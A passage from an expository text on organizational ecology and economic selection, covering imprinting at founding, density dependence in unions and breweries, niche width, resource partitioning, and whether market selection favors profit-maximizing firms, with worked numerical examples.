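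h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(cD),

where D is density at the time of founding, c is the strength of its effect, and h₀(t) is the hazard that the organization's age, current density and other conditions would otherwise produce. If c is positive, a crowded start multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

The US car industry had almost 350 producers around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945. Suppose c, the effect of each additional producer at founding on the log of a carmaker's failure hazard, were 0.002. A carmaker founded among 350 producers would then always have about 1.8 (e^0.6) times the failure hazard of one founded among 50 and facing the same current conditions.

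Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, gives two reasons why the effect might last. One is that founders in a crowded population must struggle for scarce money, staff and customers, which leaves them less time and money to build reliable routines. According to HKUST's *how gestation and birth affect survival organizations* (2010), part of this damage occurs before the launch, when organizers short of resources may end up with a less developed structure. If structures are inert, the organization may never fully make up for the poor start.

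The other reason is that established organizations already hold the best parts of the market, so newcomers have to settle for poorer ones. Carroll calls this tight niche packing. A newspaper that starts in a crowded city may survive by serving a small, scattered readership, and hire reporters and sell advertising to suit it. When a larger rival later closes, the newspaper may be badly equipped to take over the rival's readers.

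A crowded period might instead attract more weak ventures without harming any of them. The gap in failure rates between cohorts should then narrow as the weak ones fail. Suppose weak organizations have a 30 percent chance of failing each year and strong ones a 10 percent chance, and that weak ones make up 60 percent of a crowded cohort but only 20 percent of an ordinary one. The crowded cohort's failure rate would be 22 percent in the first year, against 14 percent for the ordinary cohort. By the tenth year the rates would be 12.7 and 10.5 percent. A gap that stays wide at later ages would therefore be better evidence of lasting damage. The formula above assumes that the gap never narrows, so researchers have to let c vary with age to test whether it does.

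Carroll reports that numerous studies have found this association and suggests that it may be the most robust part of ecologists' model of density. He and Hannan had proposed it to explain why the number of organizations in a population often falls sharply after peaking. They reasoned that a boom would produce many vulnerable organizations, which would keep failing after founding had slowed. But the estimated effects have rarely been large enough to explain the observed falls.

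The number of competitors may understate the pressure on a new organization. *Imprinting and Inertia* (2015) studied motorcycle makers in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. It proposed that experienced incumbents put more pressure on newcomers than young ones do, and that newcomers fare better when incumbents must divide their efforts among several entry cohorts. The results supported both ideas in every country except Australia. In three of the populations, measures based on these ideas had larger effects than density at founding (the number of competitors at that time) alone.

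### How imprints fade or give way

Some founding features disappear as the people who remember them leave. At the Silicon Valley firms' average annual turnover of 13 percent, 57 percent of the original employees would remain after four years and 25 percent after ten. At twice that turnover, the shares would be 30 and 5 percent. A firm's founding model can outlast its first employees if the firm writes the model into rules or keeps hiring people who suit it.

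Growth can also push a firm away from its founding model. Of the 156 founders, 8 had described a bureaucracy, but 26 of the chief executives did. Twelve of the new bureaucracies had begun with the engineering model and none with the commitment model. All 156 firms were still operating when the researchers sampled them, so the shift came from change within firms rather than from some firms failing. It happened within about a decade of founding.

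Later events can replace an imprint more abruptly. Marquis and Tilcsik's definition allows more than one sensitive period, and a merger or a financial crisis might open a new one. The organization may then combine features from both periods, as when a merged bank keeps one partner's lending rules and the other's branch structure. Differences between cohorts should shrink a little every year if imprints fade gradually, but hold steady and then drop around a merger or crisis if new imprints replace old ones.

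### When history is not imprinting

Critics object that researchers use "imprinting" for almost any influence of the past. A company may have an old-fashioned structure because of a decision it made at age 30, or because many small decisions gradually closed off its alternatives. Neither cause involves the sensitive period that imprinting requires. Structural inertia also differs from imprinting, since an organization can resist changing a feature whatever its origin.

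To show that founding is a sensitive period, researchers need to compare organizations that met the same conditions at different ages. If a credit shortage leaves an imprint, firms founded during it should still borrow more cautiously 20 years later than firms that were already 10 years old when it began. If both groups are equally cautious, the shortage had a lasting effect, but it did not affect new firms more than older ones.

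Much of the evidence falls short of this standard. A study that includes only density at founding and current density cannot show whether crowding at age five would have done as much harm. The Stanford researchers likewise recorded only the founder's employment model and the one in use at the time of the interview, so they could not tell whether a model adopted in a firm's fourth year would have been easier to abandon. Their results show that changing an employment model is disruptive, but they are weaker evidence that models become fixed at founding.

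### Lasting differences and selection

Selection depends on lasting differences between organizations. In the example of rigid and flexible organizations with yearly failure rates of 10 and 30 percent, the rigid share rose from 50 to 78 percent in five years because no organization changed type. If a tenth of the survivors instead pick a type at random at the end of each year, the rigid share levels off at about 81 percent rather than approaching 100. If half do so, it levels off at about 56 percent. If all do so, it returns to 50 percent every year, even though rigid organizations still fail less often.

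Imprinting can supply the lasting differences that selection acts on, even if no one chose a feature for its effect on survival. If every organization founded in an era has the same feature, selection can favor that feature only by favoring that cohort over others. The Silicon Valley founders started firms in the same region within about a decade but chose different employment models, so selection could act on those differences even among firms of the same age.

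## Crowding, specialists and generalists

Crowding at its founding can handicap an organization for life, but the number of organizations in its population also affects it later. In 1986 Hannan proposed the theory of density dependence, in which growing numbers help a new organizational form at first and harm it later.

### How numbers help and then hurt

When carmaking began in the late nineteenth century, investors were wary, customers had to learn about the product, and experienced workers were hard to find. Each new carmaker made the form more familiar and the next company easier to start. Carroll calls this legitimation, meaning that people come to take a form for granted as the natural way of doing something. The gain shrinks as the number of carmakers grows, because the two-hundredth adds little to people's acceptance of the form.

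Competition grows faster than the number of organizations, because each new one is a possible rival to all the others. Ten organizations make 45 pairs of possible rivals, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Organizations can compete without being hostile or even aware of each other. Two labor unions in the same federation still compete for members, because a worker who joins one is no longer available to the other.

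A simple formula for the yearly number of foundings, when the population contains N organizations, is

foundings = k × exp(aN − bN²),

where k sets the overall level, a measures the help from growing numbers and b the harm from crowding. Foundings peak where the slope of aN − bN² is zero. The slope is a − 2bN, so the peak is at N = a/(2b). If a is 0.02 and b is 0.0001, foundings are highest with 100 organizations.

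The failure hazard follows the mirror pattern, falling and then rising:

h = h₀ × exp(−cN + dN²),

with its lowest point at N = c/(2d). The table uses k = 5, h₀ = 0.10, c = 0.01 and d = 0.00005, which puts this low point at 100 organizations too. In a real population the two turning points could be far apart.

| Organizations | Foundings a year | Chance that each fails (%) | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
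| 10 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

This population grows as long as foundings exceed failures and levels off at about 151 organizations. Ecologists call such a limit the carrying capacity. Nobody sets it, and it can hold steady while individual organizations form and fail.

### Unions and breweries

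Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the founding half of the theory on 479 foundings of US national labor unions between 1836 and 1985. In their slightly different formula, the founding rate is proportional to N^a × exp(−bN²), where N is the number of existing unions, and peaks when N is the square root of a/(2b). In their fullest model a was 0.423 and b was 0.000021, so the peak came at about 100 unions.

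At that point the founding rate was roughly twice what it would have been with 10 unions. With 211 unions, the most that ever existed at once, it was a third below its maximum. More foundings in one year also raised the rate the next year, up to about 15 foundings, beyond which additional foundings lowered it. In related work, Hannan and Freeman found that the rate at which unions disbanded fell and then rose as their numbers grew.

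The number of unions stabilized about 40 years before union membership began to grow explosively, so the limit on their number was not simply a shortage of members. But the number of unions had a single peak, in 1954, so the most crowded years came late in their history. Anything else that discouraged new unions in the twentieth century could therefore look like an effect of crowding. Hannan and Freeman let the founding rate differ between the years before 1935, those from 1935 to 1954, and those since 1955. They also tried measures of wages, business failures, immigration and other conditions. The effect of density remained after these adjustments, though three periods are a coarse control for 150 years of labor history.

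Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence for density dependence strong, and singled out the union research and a study of American breweries by Carroll and Anand Swaminathan because both were designed to test the model. *Brewery and Brauerei* later extended the test to every brewery known to have operated in the United States or Germany between 1861 and 1988. In both countries the number of breweries grew slowly for a long time, rose sharply in the late nineteenth century, and then fell for almost a hundred years.

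The model explains the slow start and the surge but not the long fall. Carroll acknowledges that simulations of the basic model reach a peak and stay there, like the population in the table. Organizations founded in crowded conditions remain at a disadvantage, but this effect is usually too weak to produce the fall. Hannan suggested in 1995 that the effects of density fade as a population ages, because its members acquire reputations, alliances and settled positions. Estimates for five European car industries supported the idea.

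### Do numbers measure legitimacy?

Neither the union study nor the brewery studies measured whether anyone took these organizations for granted. In 1989 the sociologist Lynne Zucker objected that researchers were attributing the effect of the number of organizations to legitimacy, although nobody had shown that the two rise together. She also pointed out that a form can lose legitimacy late in its history, as the Dutch fur industry did. Failure rates might then rise in a crowded population for reasons other than competition.

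Carroll and Hannan replied that institutional theorists, who study how norms and beliefs shape organizations, had themselves treated legitimacy indirectly. They saw no need to observe it. Carroll later added that waiting for a way to measure what people took for granted a century ago could delay research for a long time.

That is a fair reason to use an indirect measure, but it does not rule out other explanations. Singh and Lumsden note that early growth in the number of semiconductor firms may have helped because firms copied one another's technical skills. Numbers can also grow without establishing a form, as in the research Haveman and David describe on makers of disk arrays, which combine many disk drives into one storage system. Most of these firms came from other fields and remained known for their work there, so people did not come to see disk-array makers as a distinct kind of company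 even as their numbers grew. Zucker was right at least that a count of organizations is a poor measure of legitimacy when outsiders do not recognize them as one kind.

European carmakers provide better evidence that legitimation and competition are separate processes. Ideas about what a carmaker is cross borders more easily than factories, products and workers do, so carmakers abroad should help to legitimate the form without adding much competition. In 1995, Hannan, Carroll and coauthors found that carmakers did benefit from the industry's growth in other European countries and competed mainly with firms in their own. However, technical knowledge also crosses borders, so some of the benefit may have come from learning rather than legitimacy.

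Density counts every organization equally, which is another weakness, since a large company presumably takes more customers from its rivals than a workshop does. When William Barnett and Terry Amburgey weighted early telephone companies by size and added this measure to the model alongside density, the predicted pattern for density disappeared. Carroll answers that many later studies controlled for size and still found the pattern. He also warns against leaving small firms out. A rule that counted only carmakers producing at least ten cars a year would omit Buick and Packard in their earliest years.

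### Fragile organizations in a growing population

Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput raised a different objection in 1991. They argued that unrecorded differences among organizations could make failure rates fall as a population grows, even if legitimacy had no effect.

Suppose 20 organizations enter an initially empty field every year. Ten are sturdy, with a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, and ten are fragile, with a 30 percent chance. The failure rate in the first year is 20 percent. By the tenth year there are about 98 organizations, and the rate has fallen to 16.6 percent only because the fragile ones fail sooner, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones. In a plot of failure rate against density, growing numbers would appear to protect organizations, although density has no effect on any of them.

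Hannan, Barron and Carroll (1991) replied in *On the Interpretation of Density Dependence in Rates of Organizational Mortality*. Carroll's more general answer to the problem of hidden differences is that researchers who study one population closely learn which differences matter and can control for them.

Comparing organizations of the same age also helps. In the example, 20 percent of organizations fail in their first year however many others exist, so the false effect of density disappears. With real data, the correction works only as well as the model describes the effect of age. Petersen and Koput's objection has more difficulty explaining the findings on founding, because the loss of fragile organizations would not by itself encourage people to start new ones. However, unrecorded changes in demand could both encourage founding and raise the number of organizations at the same time.

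Several studies found the predicted pattern for foundings but not for failures, a result that fits neither account. Carroll and Hannan attributed this to records that begin too late to cover the early phase, when growing numbers help organizations survive. Singh and Lumsden thought this was only part of the explanation, because the same incomplete records had produced the expected results for foundings.

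### Niche width and the length of bad spells

Organizations compete more when they need more of the same things. Day care centers in Toronto failed more often when many others enrolled children of the same ages, and less often when the ages differed. An organization's niche width is the range of customers or conditions it can live on. Specialists have a narrow niche, and generalists have a wide one. One specialist, a union of skilled currency printers founded in 1899, never had more than 300 members and was still active in 1985.

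The usual argument for generalism is that it spreads risk across products, as a chain spreads it across branches. But a generalist constantly has to maintain staff, equipment and skills that it does not always need.

Suppose a seafood restaurant in a tourist town makes $6,000 in a good month and loses $4,000 in a bad one. Half of all months are good, so it averages $1,000 a month. A generalist restaurant with a longer menu makes $500 every month. Both keep $10,000 in reserve, and their owners take out anything above that.

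If good and bad months alternate, the seafood restaurant's reserve never drops below $6,000, and it makes twice as much as the generalist. If good and bad spells each last six months, it runs out of money in the third bad month, while the generalist stays in business. If the swings are small, and the specialist makes $1,500 in good months and $500 in bad ones, it never loses money, so the length of the spells does not matter.

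Freeman and Hannan built their theory of niche width on two properties of the environment, variability and grain, which they took from the biologist Richard Levins. Variability is the size of the swings in conditions, and grain is how those swings are spread over time. Conditions change often in a fine-grained environment, while in a coarse-grained one they stay the same for long periods.

| | Small variation | Large variation |
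|---|---|---|
| Short spells (fine grain) | Specialists survive better | Specialists survive better |
| Long spells (coarse grain) | Specialists survive better | Generalists survive better |

These predictions assume that no single design copes well with both conditions. Levins expressed this assumption with a fitness set, which plots every possible design by its results in each condition. In the restaurant example with large swings, the seafood restaurant is at (6, −4), in thousands of dollars, and a restaurant with the opposite specialty would be at (−4, 6). The straight line between them passes through (1, 1), and the generalist, at (0.5, 0.5), falls short of it. The set is called concave when the mixed designs fall short of the line in this way. If a generalist could make $2,000 in each condition, the set would not be concave, and the generalist would do better than either specialist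 however long the spells lasted.

### Restaurants in 18 California cities

Freeman and Hannan (1983), in *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, tested the theory on restaurants in 18 California cities, chosen to differ as much as possible in variability and grain. They measured both from how demand changed over the year. They classified the restaurants by their menus, counting those with a short menu built around one type of food as specialists.

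The results strongly supported Freeman and Hannan's theory where conditions were coarse-grained (long spells), but only weakly where they were fine-grained (short spells). Earlier organization theory also predicted that generalists do better when variation is large and specialists when it is small, however long the spells last. The predictions differ only for large variation in short spells, where the older theory favors generalists and Freeman and Hannan's favors specialists. The strong support therefore came from conditions where both theories make the same prediction, so it doesn't favor one over the other. Support was weak in the fine-grained conditions, the only ones where the predictions can differ.

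Scott Herriott objected in 1987 that Freeman and Hannan had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own theory. With a concave fitness set, large variation and long spells, biologists would expect a polymorphic population, meaning a mixture of specialized types. The population would cope with every condition, although no single member would. A tourist town might then have summer restaurants and winter restaurants, and few that tried to suit both seasons.

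Freeman and Hannan replied that polymorphism is unlikely in an organization as simple as a restaurant, so generalists prevail, while a multinational conglomerate can contain many specialized divisions. This explains why a single restaurant does not divide itself into specialists, but it is less convincing for a whole town, which could have a mixture of specialized restaurants even if each one was simple.

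Another disadvantage of a wide niche is that it overlaps with the niches of more competitors. Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001), in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, examined this among carmakers in France, Germany and Britain, measuring niche width by the range of engine sizes a company offered. They expected a wide range to protect carmakers from the large, irregular changes in tastes and technology, but also to expose them to more rivals. Competitive pressure raised the risk of failure. It also pushed companies to change their range, which was itself risky.

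### Small firms at the edges of a concentrated market

*Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, by Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, describes industries in which small specialists multiplied as large firms became more dominant, although many theories imply that small firms should struggle as a few large ones take over. Carroll had proposed the theory of resource partitioning in 1985 to explain this pattern. It applies to markets where large producers have much lower costs and most customers have similar tastes, with smaller groups whose tastes differ.

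Suppose a city has 100,000 newspaper readers, whose tastes fall at seven positions along a line.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 4,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Three generalist papers cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, and papers that cover the same position split its readers equally. The central paper has 58,000 readers and each of the others has 21,000. Each reader brings in $30 a year after printing and delivery costs, and a generalist has overheads of $600,000 a year, so it needs 20,000 readers to break even. All three therefore survive. Because generalists can charge less than small papers, readers in this example buy a small paper only if no generalist covers their tastes. At this stage, no small paper could survive.

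Then the generalists' overheads rise to $750,000, perhaps because they all need faster presses, and each paper now needs 25,000 readers. The two outer papers close. The central paper picks up the readers it used to share with them and now has 76,000, but the 24,000 readers at positions 1, 2, 6 and 7 have no paper. A specialist with overheads of $120,000 needs only 4,000 readers, so there is room for six of them. The city ends up with seven papers instead of three, even though the largest paper's share of readers has grown from 58 to 76 percent.

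The result depends on the central paper staying where it is. If it widened its coverage to positions 2 to 6, it would reach 92,000 readers and leave room for only two specialists. But a product aimed at everyone can lose some of its appeal. Haveman and David describe a study of American feature films which found that films spanning several genres drew larger audiences but appealed to them less than single-genre films did.

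### Newspapers and beer

Carroll first developed the theory for newspapers. Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn (2002), in *Resource distributions and market partitioning*, tested it on Dutch daily papers between 1968 and 1994. National papers, the generalists, became more dominant in provinces where readers were alike in age, religion, politics and education. Those provinces also favored specialist papers, at least where readers were not completely alike. This exception fits the example, since a city with all its readers at position 4 would have no edges for specialists to occupy.

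The best-known case is American beer. By 1983 the number of brewing companies had fallen to 43. It then rose to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002). The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond counts 3,418 craft breweries in 2014, including 615 that opened that year. Nearly all the newcomers of the 1980s and 1990s were small. Of the 200 breweries that Carroll and Swaminathan identified in late 1989, 25 were mass producers, 71 were microbreweries and 104 were brewpubs, which sell beer where they make it.

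Large brewers had the money and skill to make beer like the small brewers', and by 1995 most of them sold at least one product aimed at the same drinkers. Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, argue that the small brewers were protected by their identity. Many of their customers wanted beer from a small, traditional producer, and a mass producer could not become one by changing a recipe. Contract brewers, which sell specialty beer made with other companies' equipment, had a weaker claim to be authentic, although where the beer was made should have made little difference if taste alone mattered.

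The density model does not easily explain this revival. People still knew what a brewery was in 1983, when there were few of them, so the later growth can hardly reflect the old form becoming accepted again. Carroll and Swaminathan proposed that microbreweries and brewpubs each had to win acceptance as new forms, and found that growth in their numbers had positive effects, as the model predicts for a new form. In this account, legitimation and resource partitioning worked together. Concentration left room at the edges of the market, and the first small brewers made it easier for others to follow.

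The economist Victor Tremblay objected to analyzing the small brewers together with the mass producers. Tremblay argued that a 5 percent rise in the price of Budweiser would lead few of its drinkers to switch to ales that cost twice as much. This is a reason to doubt a model in which every brewery competes equally with every other, but it does little to weaken resource partitioning, which predicts that the two groups will end up serving different customers.

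Brewing alone is weak evidence for what caused the revival, because drinkers' tastes and brewing equipment also changed while the industry became concentrated. Carroll finds both explanations unsatisfactory even for beer, and objects that such accounts usually work only in hindsight. His stronger argument is that studies of winemaking, banking, medical imaging and other industries have also supported the theory, and brewing equipment cannot explain those results.

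### Why the largest or broadest organization does not always win

Niche-width theory and resource partitioning both predict when specialists will thrive. Niche-width theory is about how an organization should cope with conditions that change over time, and its prediction depends on how large the changes are and how long each spell lasts. Resource partitioning is about where specialists can find customers when large generalists compete for the center of a market. Its prediction depends on how concentrated the generalists are and how varied customers' tastes are.

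Both theories can be right about the same organization. A microbrewery may be safe from the large brewers because they don't compete for its customers, and still close during a three-year slump in demand for strong ale. A researcher who finds a town full of thriving specialists cannot tell which theory explains them without measuring both the town's slumps in demand and the dominance of its generalists.

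Size and breadth are also separate advantages. Ford sold more than 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927 and for part of that time held over half the world car market, while offering a single model with one engine at a time. As a specialist in the center of the market, it got the cost advantages of size without the expense of variety. In resource partitioning, the organizations in most danger are often mid-sized generalists, like the outer newspapers in the example. They can't match the leader's costs because they are too small, and their offerings are too broad to be any customer's first choice.

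Large organizations may survive without being strong competitors. Barnett argued in 1995 that a large organization's successful activities can support others that would fail on their own, and that its standing with governments and other institutions may also protect it. His estimates for breweries and telephone companies supported this view. Older organizations put more pressure on their rivals, but less so if they were large. Barnett suggested that an industry made up of a few such large organizations would eventually attract a new wave of founders.

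## Whether market selection makes firms behave as if they maximized profit

If large organizations can survive without being strong competitors, the survivors of selection are not necessarily the most efficient organizations. Many economists have assumed that they are. Standard economic models assume that each firm chooses the output or price that maximizes its profit, although few managers know their costs and customers well enough to do so. One defense of these models, called the market selection hypothesis, is that competition eliminates the firms that fall short, so the survivors behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers intend.

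### Alchian's case for positive profits

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that nobody can follow the advice to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Suppose one product could bring anything from a loss of $1 million to a profit of $3 million, and another a profit of $400,000 to $800,000. A manager can prefer one range to the other but cannot know which product will earn more.

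Selection can work even if no firm knows how to maximize profit. Profitable firms stay in business while those that make losses disappear, and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf."

In Alchian's best-known illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. These travelers were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations were moved to another road, the traffic would soon be there instead, even though no traveler had changed route.

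Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if their heirs took over, about a dozen after a thousand. The share still playing after n tosses is roughly √(2/(πn)), which gives 78 and 8 pairs instead. A business that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can judge how likely that is without knowing how many businesses started out.

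Economists can predict how an industry will respond to a change in costs even if no firm responds deliberately. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer that it will not adjust its workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. If 50 firms use four workers per machine and 50 use six, and 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second fail, the average number of workers per machine among surviving firms falls from 5 to about 4.9. The Price equation attributes this whole change to sorting, because no firm changed its own ratio of workers to machines.

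Alchian thought real managers were more active than this. They copy what successful firms have in common, which is how conventions such as a standard markup spread. They copy imperfectly, and some of the accidental differences turn out to be improvements, which others then copy. Managers also experiment, but Alchian doubted that trial and error leads them to the best practice. A nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may never reach the top of the pile, because it would have to go down first.

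### Friedman's stronger claim

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He proposed that, in a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and pursued the highest expected returns. He compared them to expert billiard players, who make shots as if they had worked out the geometry and physics, and would not be experts otherwise. Similarly, he argued, a firm could be guided by habit, chance or calculation, but it would be unlikely to stay in business for long if its behavior was far from maximizing. Friedman gave more weight to the record of predictions based on the assumption, which he thought evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict.

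Friedman's claim is stronger than Alchian's because beating one's rivals is easier than doing as well as possible. Suppose the cheapest way to make a chair costs $80, but the only two manufacturers spend $100 and $110. If the price settles at $105, the first survives and the second closes. The survivor still spends 25 percent more than necessary, and selection cannot replace it with a manufacturer that spends $80 if nobody has founded one. Alchian warned that economists might be too optimistic if they expected behavior to converge on what firms with perfect foresight would have chosen.

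According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the economist Stephen Enke took a position between the two in 1951. He thought that the surviving firms would come close to maximizing profit, through luck or skill, but only where firms competed actively.

### Habits, entry and routines

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 to comparing firms with organisms. Animals inherit their traits and produce more young than can survive, which makes competition inevitable. Firms do neither. People start them, usually in the hope of profit, so a theory that leaves out motives cannot explain why there are enough firms to compete. Penrose added that firms may change their surroundings as well as adapt to them. Alchian replied that the biological comparison only illustrated his argument, which did not depend on it. This is a fair answer for existing firms, since a profit keeps a firm open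 whatever its managers want. But selection also needs a supply of new firms, which depends partly on people's motives.

In 1964 Sidney Winter examined what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work. Selection can spread a way of behaving only if firms keep to it long enough for the resulting profits to affect their survival or growth. Friedman had allowed that even chance might guide a firm, but if firms pick their prices at random every year, there are no lasting differences between them for selection to act on.

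A habit that survives selection may maximize profit only under some conditions. Suppose a 1 percent price increase cuts sales by 5 percent. The most profitable price is then 25 percent above unit cost, and firms that always add 25 percent may outlast the rest without knowing why the rule works. If customers become less sensitive to price, so that a 1 percent increase cuts sales by only 3 percent, the best markup rises to 50 percent. The surviving firms will still add 25 percent, so an economist who assumed they maximize profit would wrongly predict a price increase.

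Entry can also keep firms that do not maximize profit in the market, just as a steady supply of newcomers kept flexible organizations in the population in the earlier example. If people keep founding such firms, the assumption that every firm maximizes profit will be wrong for part of the market at any given time.

In a 1982 book, Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory around routines, a firm's lasting habits of producing, pricing, investing and looking for improvements. They gave routines a role like that of genes. Blume and Easley describe a version in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, all have access to the same technology, and prices are fixed. Firms with the most profitable routines then grow fastest, and in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximized profit. Nelson and Winter recognized, however, that a different routine may become the most profitable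 when market conditions change.

### A two-firm example of spite

Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that a firm with market power can sometimes outlast its rivals by giving up profit to harm them more than it harms itself. Schaffer called this spiteful behavior. It makes the firm less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

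Suppose firms A and B sell an identical product that costs $10 a unit to make, and the price in dollars is 130 minus their total output. If A makes a units and B makes b, A's profit is a × (120 − a − b), which is highest when a is half of 120 − b. Likewise, B's profit is highest when b is half of 120 − a. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, both make 40 units. The table shows what happens when A makes 60 instead.

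| A's output | B's output | Price ($) | A's profit ($) | B's profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 65 | 5 | −300 | −325 |

If B stays at 40 units, A's expansion reduces A's profit by $400 and B's by $800. If B instead cuts its output to 30 units, its most profitable response, it earns half as much as A.

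A's profit minus B's is (a − b) × (price − 10), where a and b are their outputs, so the larger producer earns more when the price is above cost and less when it is below. If A makes 60 units, it never earns less than B. If B makes fewer than 60, the price stays above $10 and A earns more, and if B makes more than 60, the price drops below $10 and B loses more. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, prove that no other output gives this guarantee. They imagine a company that offers a bonus to whichever of its two plant managers earns the higher profit. Both managers choose the unbeatable output, and the company makes no profit.

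Earning more than a rival affects which firm survives only if the rival is at risk of closing. Suppose each firm also has fixed costs of $1,000. When both produce 40 units, each earns a profit of $600. If A produces 60 and B chooses its most profitable output in response, A earns $800 and B loses $100, so B eventually closes. Sixty units is also the most profitable output for a firm with no competitors. An economist who arrived after B closed would therefore find A maximizing its profit, although B, not A, had done so while they competed.

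A defender of Friedman could correctly answer that A was the better maximizer in this example, because driving B out earned it more in the end. The example shows only that selection can work against firms that maximize current profit while taking their rivals' output as given, but the standard model of such markets describes firms this way.

Spite makes less difference when there are many firms or when their products differ. With 11 firms instead of two, total output would be 110 units if all maximized profit, close to the 120 at which price equals cost. If there are two firms but their products are imperfect substitutes, so that each unit lowers the rival's price by 50 cents instead of a dollar, each firm's unbeatable output is still 60 units. Each then earns $1,800 before fixed costs, compared with $2,304 if both maximized profit.

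*Economic Darwinism* (Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen, 2006) models a market in which newcomers that may behave in any way sometimes replace the least profitable firms, and every firm occasionally changes its behavior at random. When random changes are rare, the market spends nearly all its time in states where no firm could get ahead of the others by changing alone. In these states, price equals cost if firms choose their output, but not necessarily if they set prices for differentiated products. In one example with no production costs, two firms would charge 0.67 in the long run, compared with 0.80 if both maximized profit and 1 if they colluded.

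### When maximizers run out of money

Maximizing profit can also leave a firm with too little protection against bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms whose earnings vary randomly and which fail when their capital runs out. They defined profit as the expected total of payments to the owners, with later payments counting for less. They assumed diminishing returns, so each extra dollar kept in the firm adds less to future earnings than the one before. Once its capital reaches a certain level, a profit-maximizing firm therefore pays any further earnings to its owners. Because its capital never rises above that level, the firm is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses up its capital.

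A firm that pays out less can keep building its reserves. Suppose two firms each start with $300,000. Each gains $110,000 in a good year, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses $90,000 in a bad one, for an average gain of $30,000. The firm that maximizes profit does best by paying out everything above $300,000. Four bad years in a row will always close it. The average wait for such a run is 63 years, and other mixtures of good and bad years can close it sooner. The cautious firm pays out $10,000 every year, so its reserves rise or fall by $100,000. The chance that they ever reach zero is (0.4 / 0.6)³, or about 30 percent, so the firm has about a 70 percent chance of surviving forever.

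The cautious firm still has to attract investors. Dutta and Radner show that this is possible when the most promising businesses can earn more than the going rate of return. An entrepreneur can then give up part of the surplus and still offer investors what they could get elsewhere. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, practically all those that survive for a long time will not have maximized profit. This holds even if new firms keep arriving.

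The theorem gives no time frame for this, and the maximizer in the example may well last for decades. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, which might change the result because a firm with large idle reserves is an attractive target.

### Prices, investors and mistaken beliefs

Maximizers can drive out other firms without producing the market that standard models predict. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modeled firms that pay for their inputs out of retained earnings, with prices that change as firms grow. If owners are equally patient, a maximizer drives out a rival that consistently earns a lower return, yet the market may never reach a stable state. Suppose one kind of factory is the most profitable while fuel is cheap. As these factories expand, they push up the price of fuel until a kind that uses less fuel becomes more profitable. Fuel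 gets cheaper again as the second kind takes over. If prices react strongly enough, such cycles can continue indefinitely, with too much money in one technology and too little in the other.

Firms can also raise money from investors. If all investors had correct beliefs and markets were complete, meaning that investors could trade contracts on every possible outcome, nobody would fund a firm that did not maximize profit, so there would be no such firms for selection to remove. When some investors are mistaken, badly run firms can stay open for as long as those investors have money to put into them.

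In complete markets, investors with mistaken beliefs tend to lose wealth to those with accurate ones. Suppose two people bet against each other every year on whether a certain day will be wet, and the true chance is 50 percent. One believes the chance is 50 percent and the other 70 percent, and they divide their stakes between wet and dry according to these beliefs. The mistaken bettor's wealth, relative to the other's, is multiplied by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 when the day is wet and by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 when it is dry. One wet day and one dry day together multiply it by 0.84. If the two began with equal wealth, after ten of each the mistaken bettor has about 17 percent as much as the other.

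Patience can reverse this outcome. If the mistaken bettor saves 99 percent of their wealth each year and the accurate one 90 percent, the two-year multiple becomes 0.84 × 1.1², or 1.016, and the mistaken bettor slowly pulls ahead.

In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley report the general result that only traders with correct beliefs survive when markets are complete, the economy's resources are bounded, all traders are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs. Traders' attitudes toward risk don't affect who survives. The result can fail if markets are incomplete. Overoptimistic investors may push asset prices so high that accurate investors reasonably spend more and save less, which shrinks the accurate investors' share of the wealth. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can buy contracts on every possible outcome, so the theorem only weakly supports Friedman.

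### Productive plants and profitable ones

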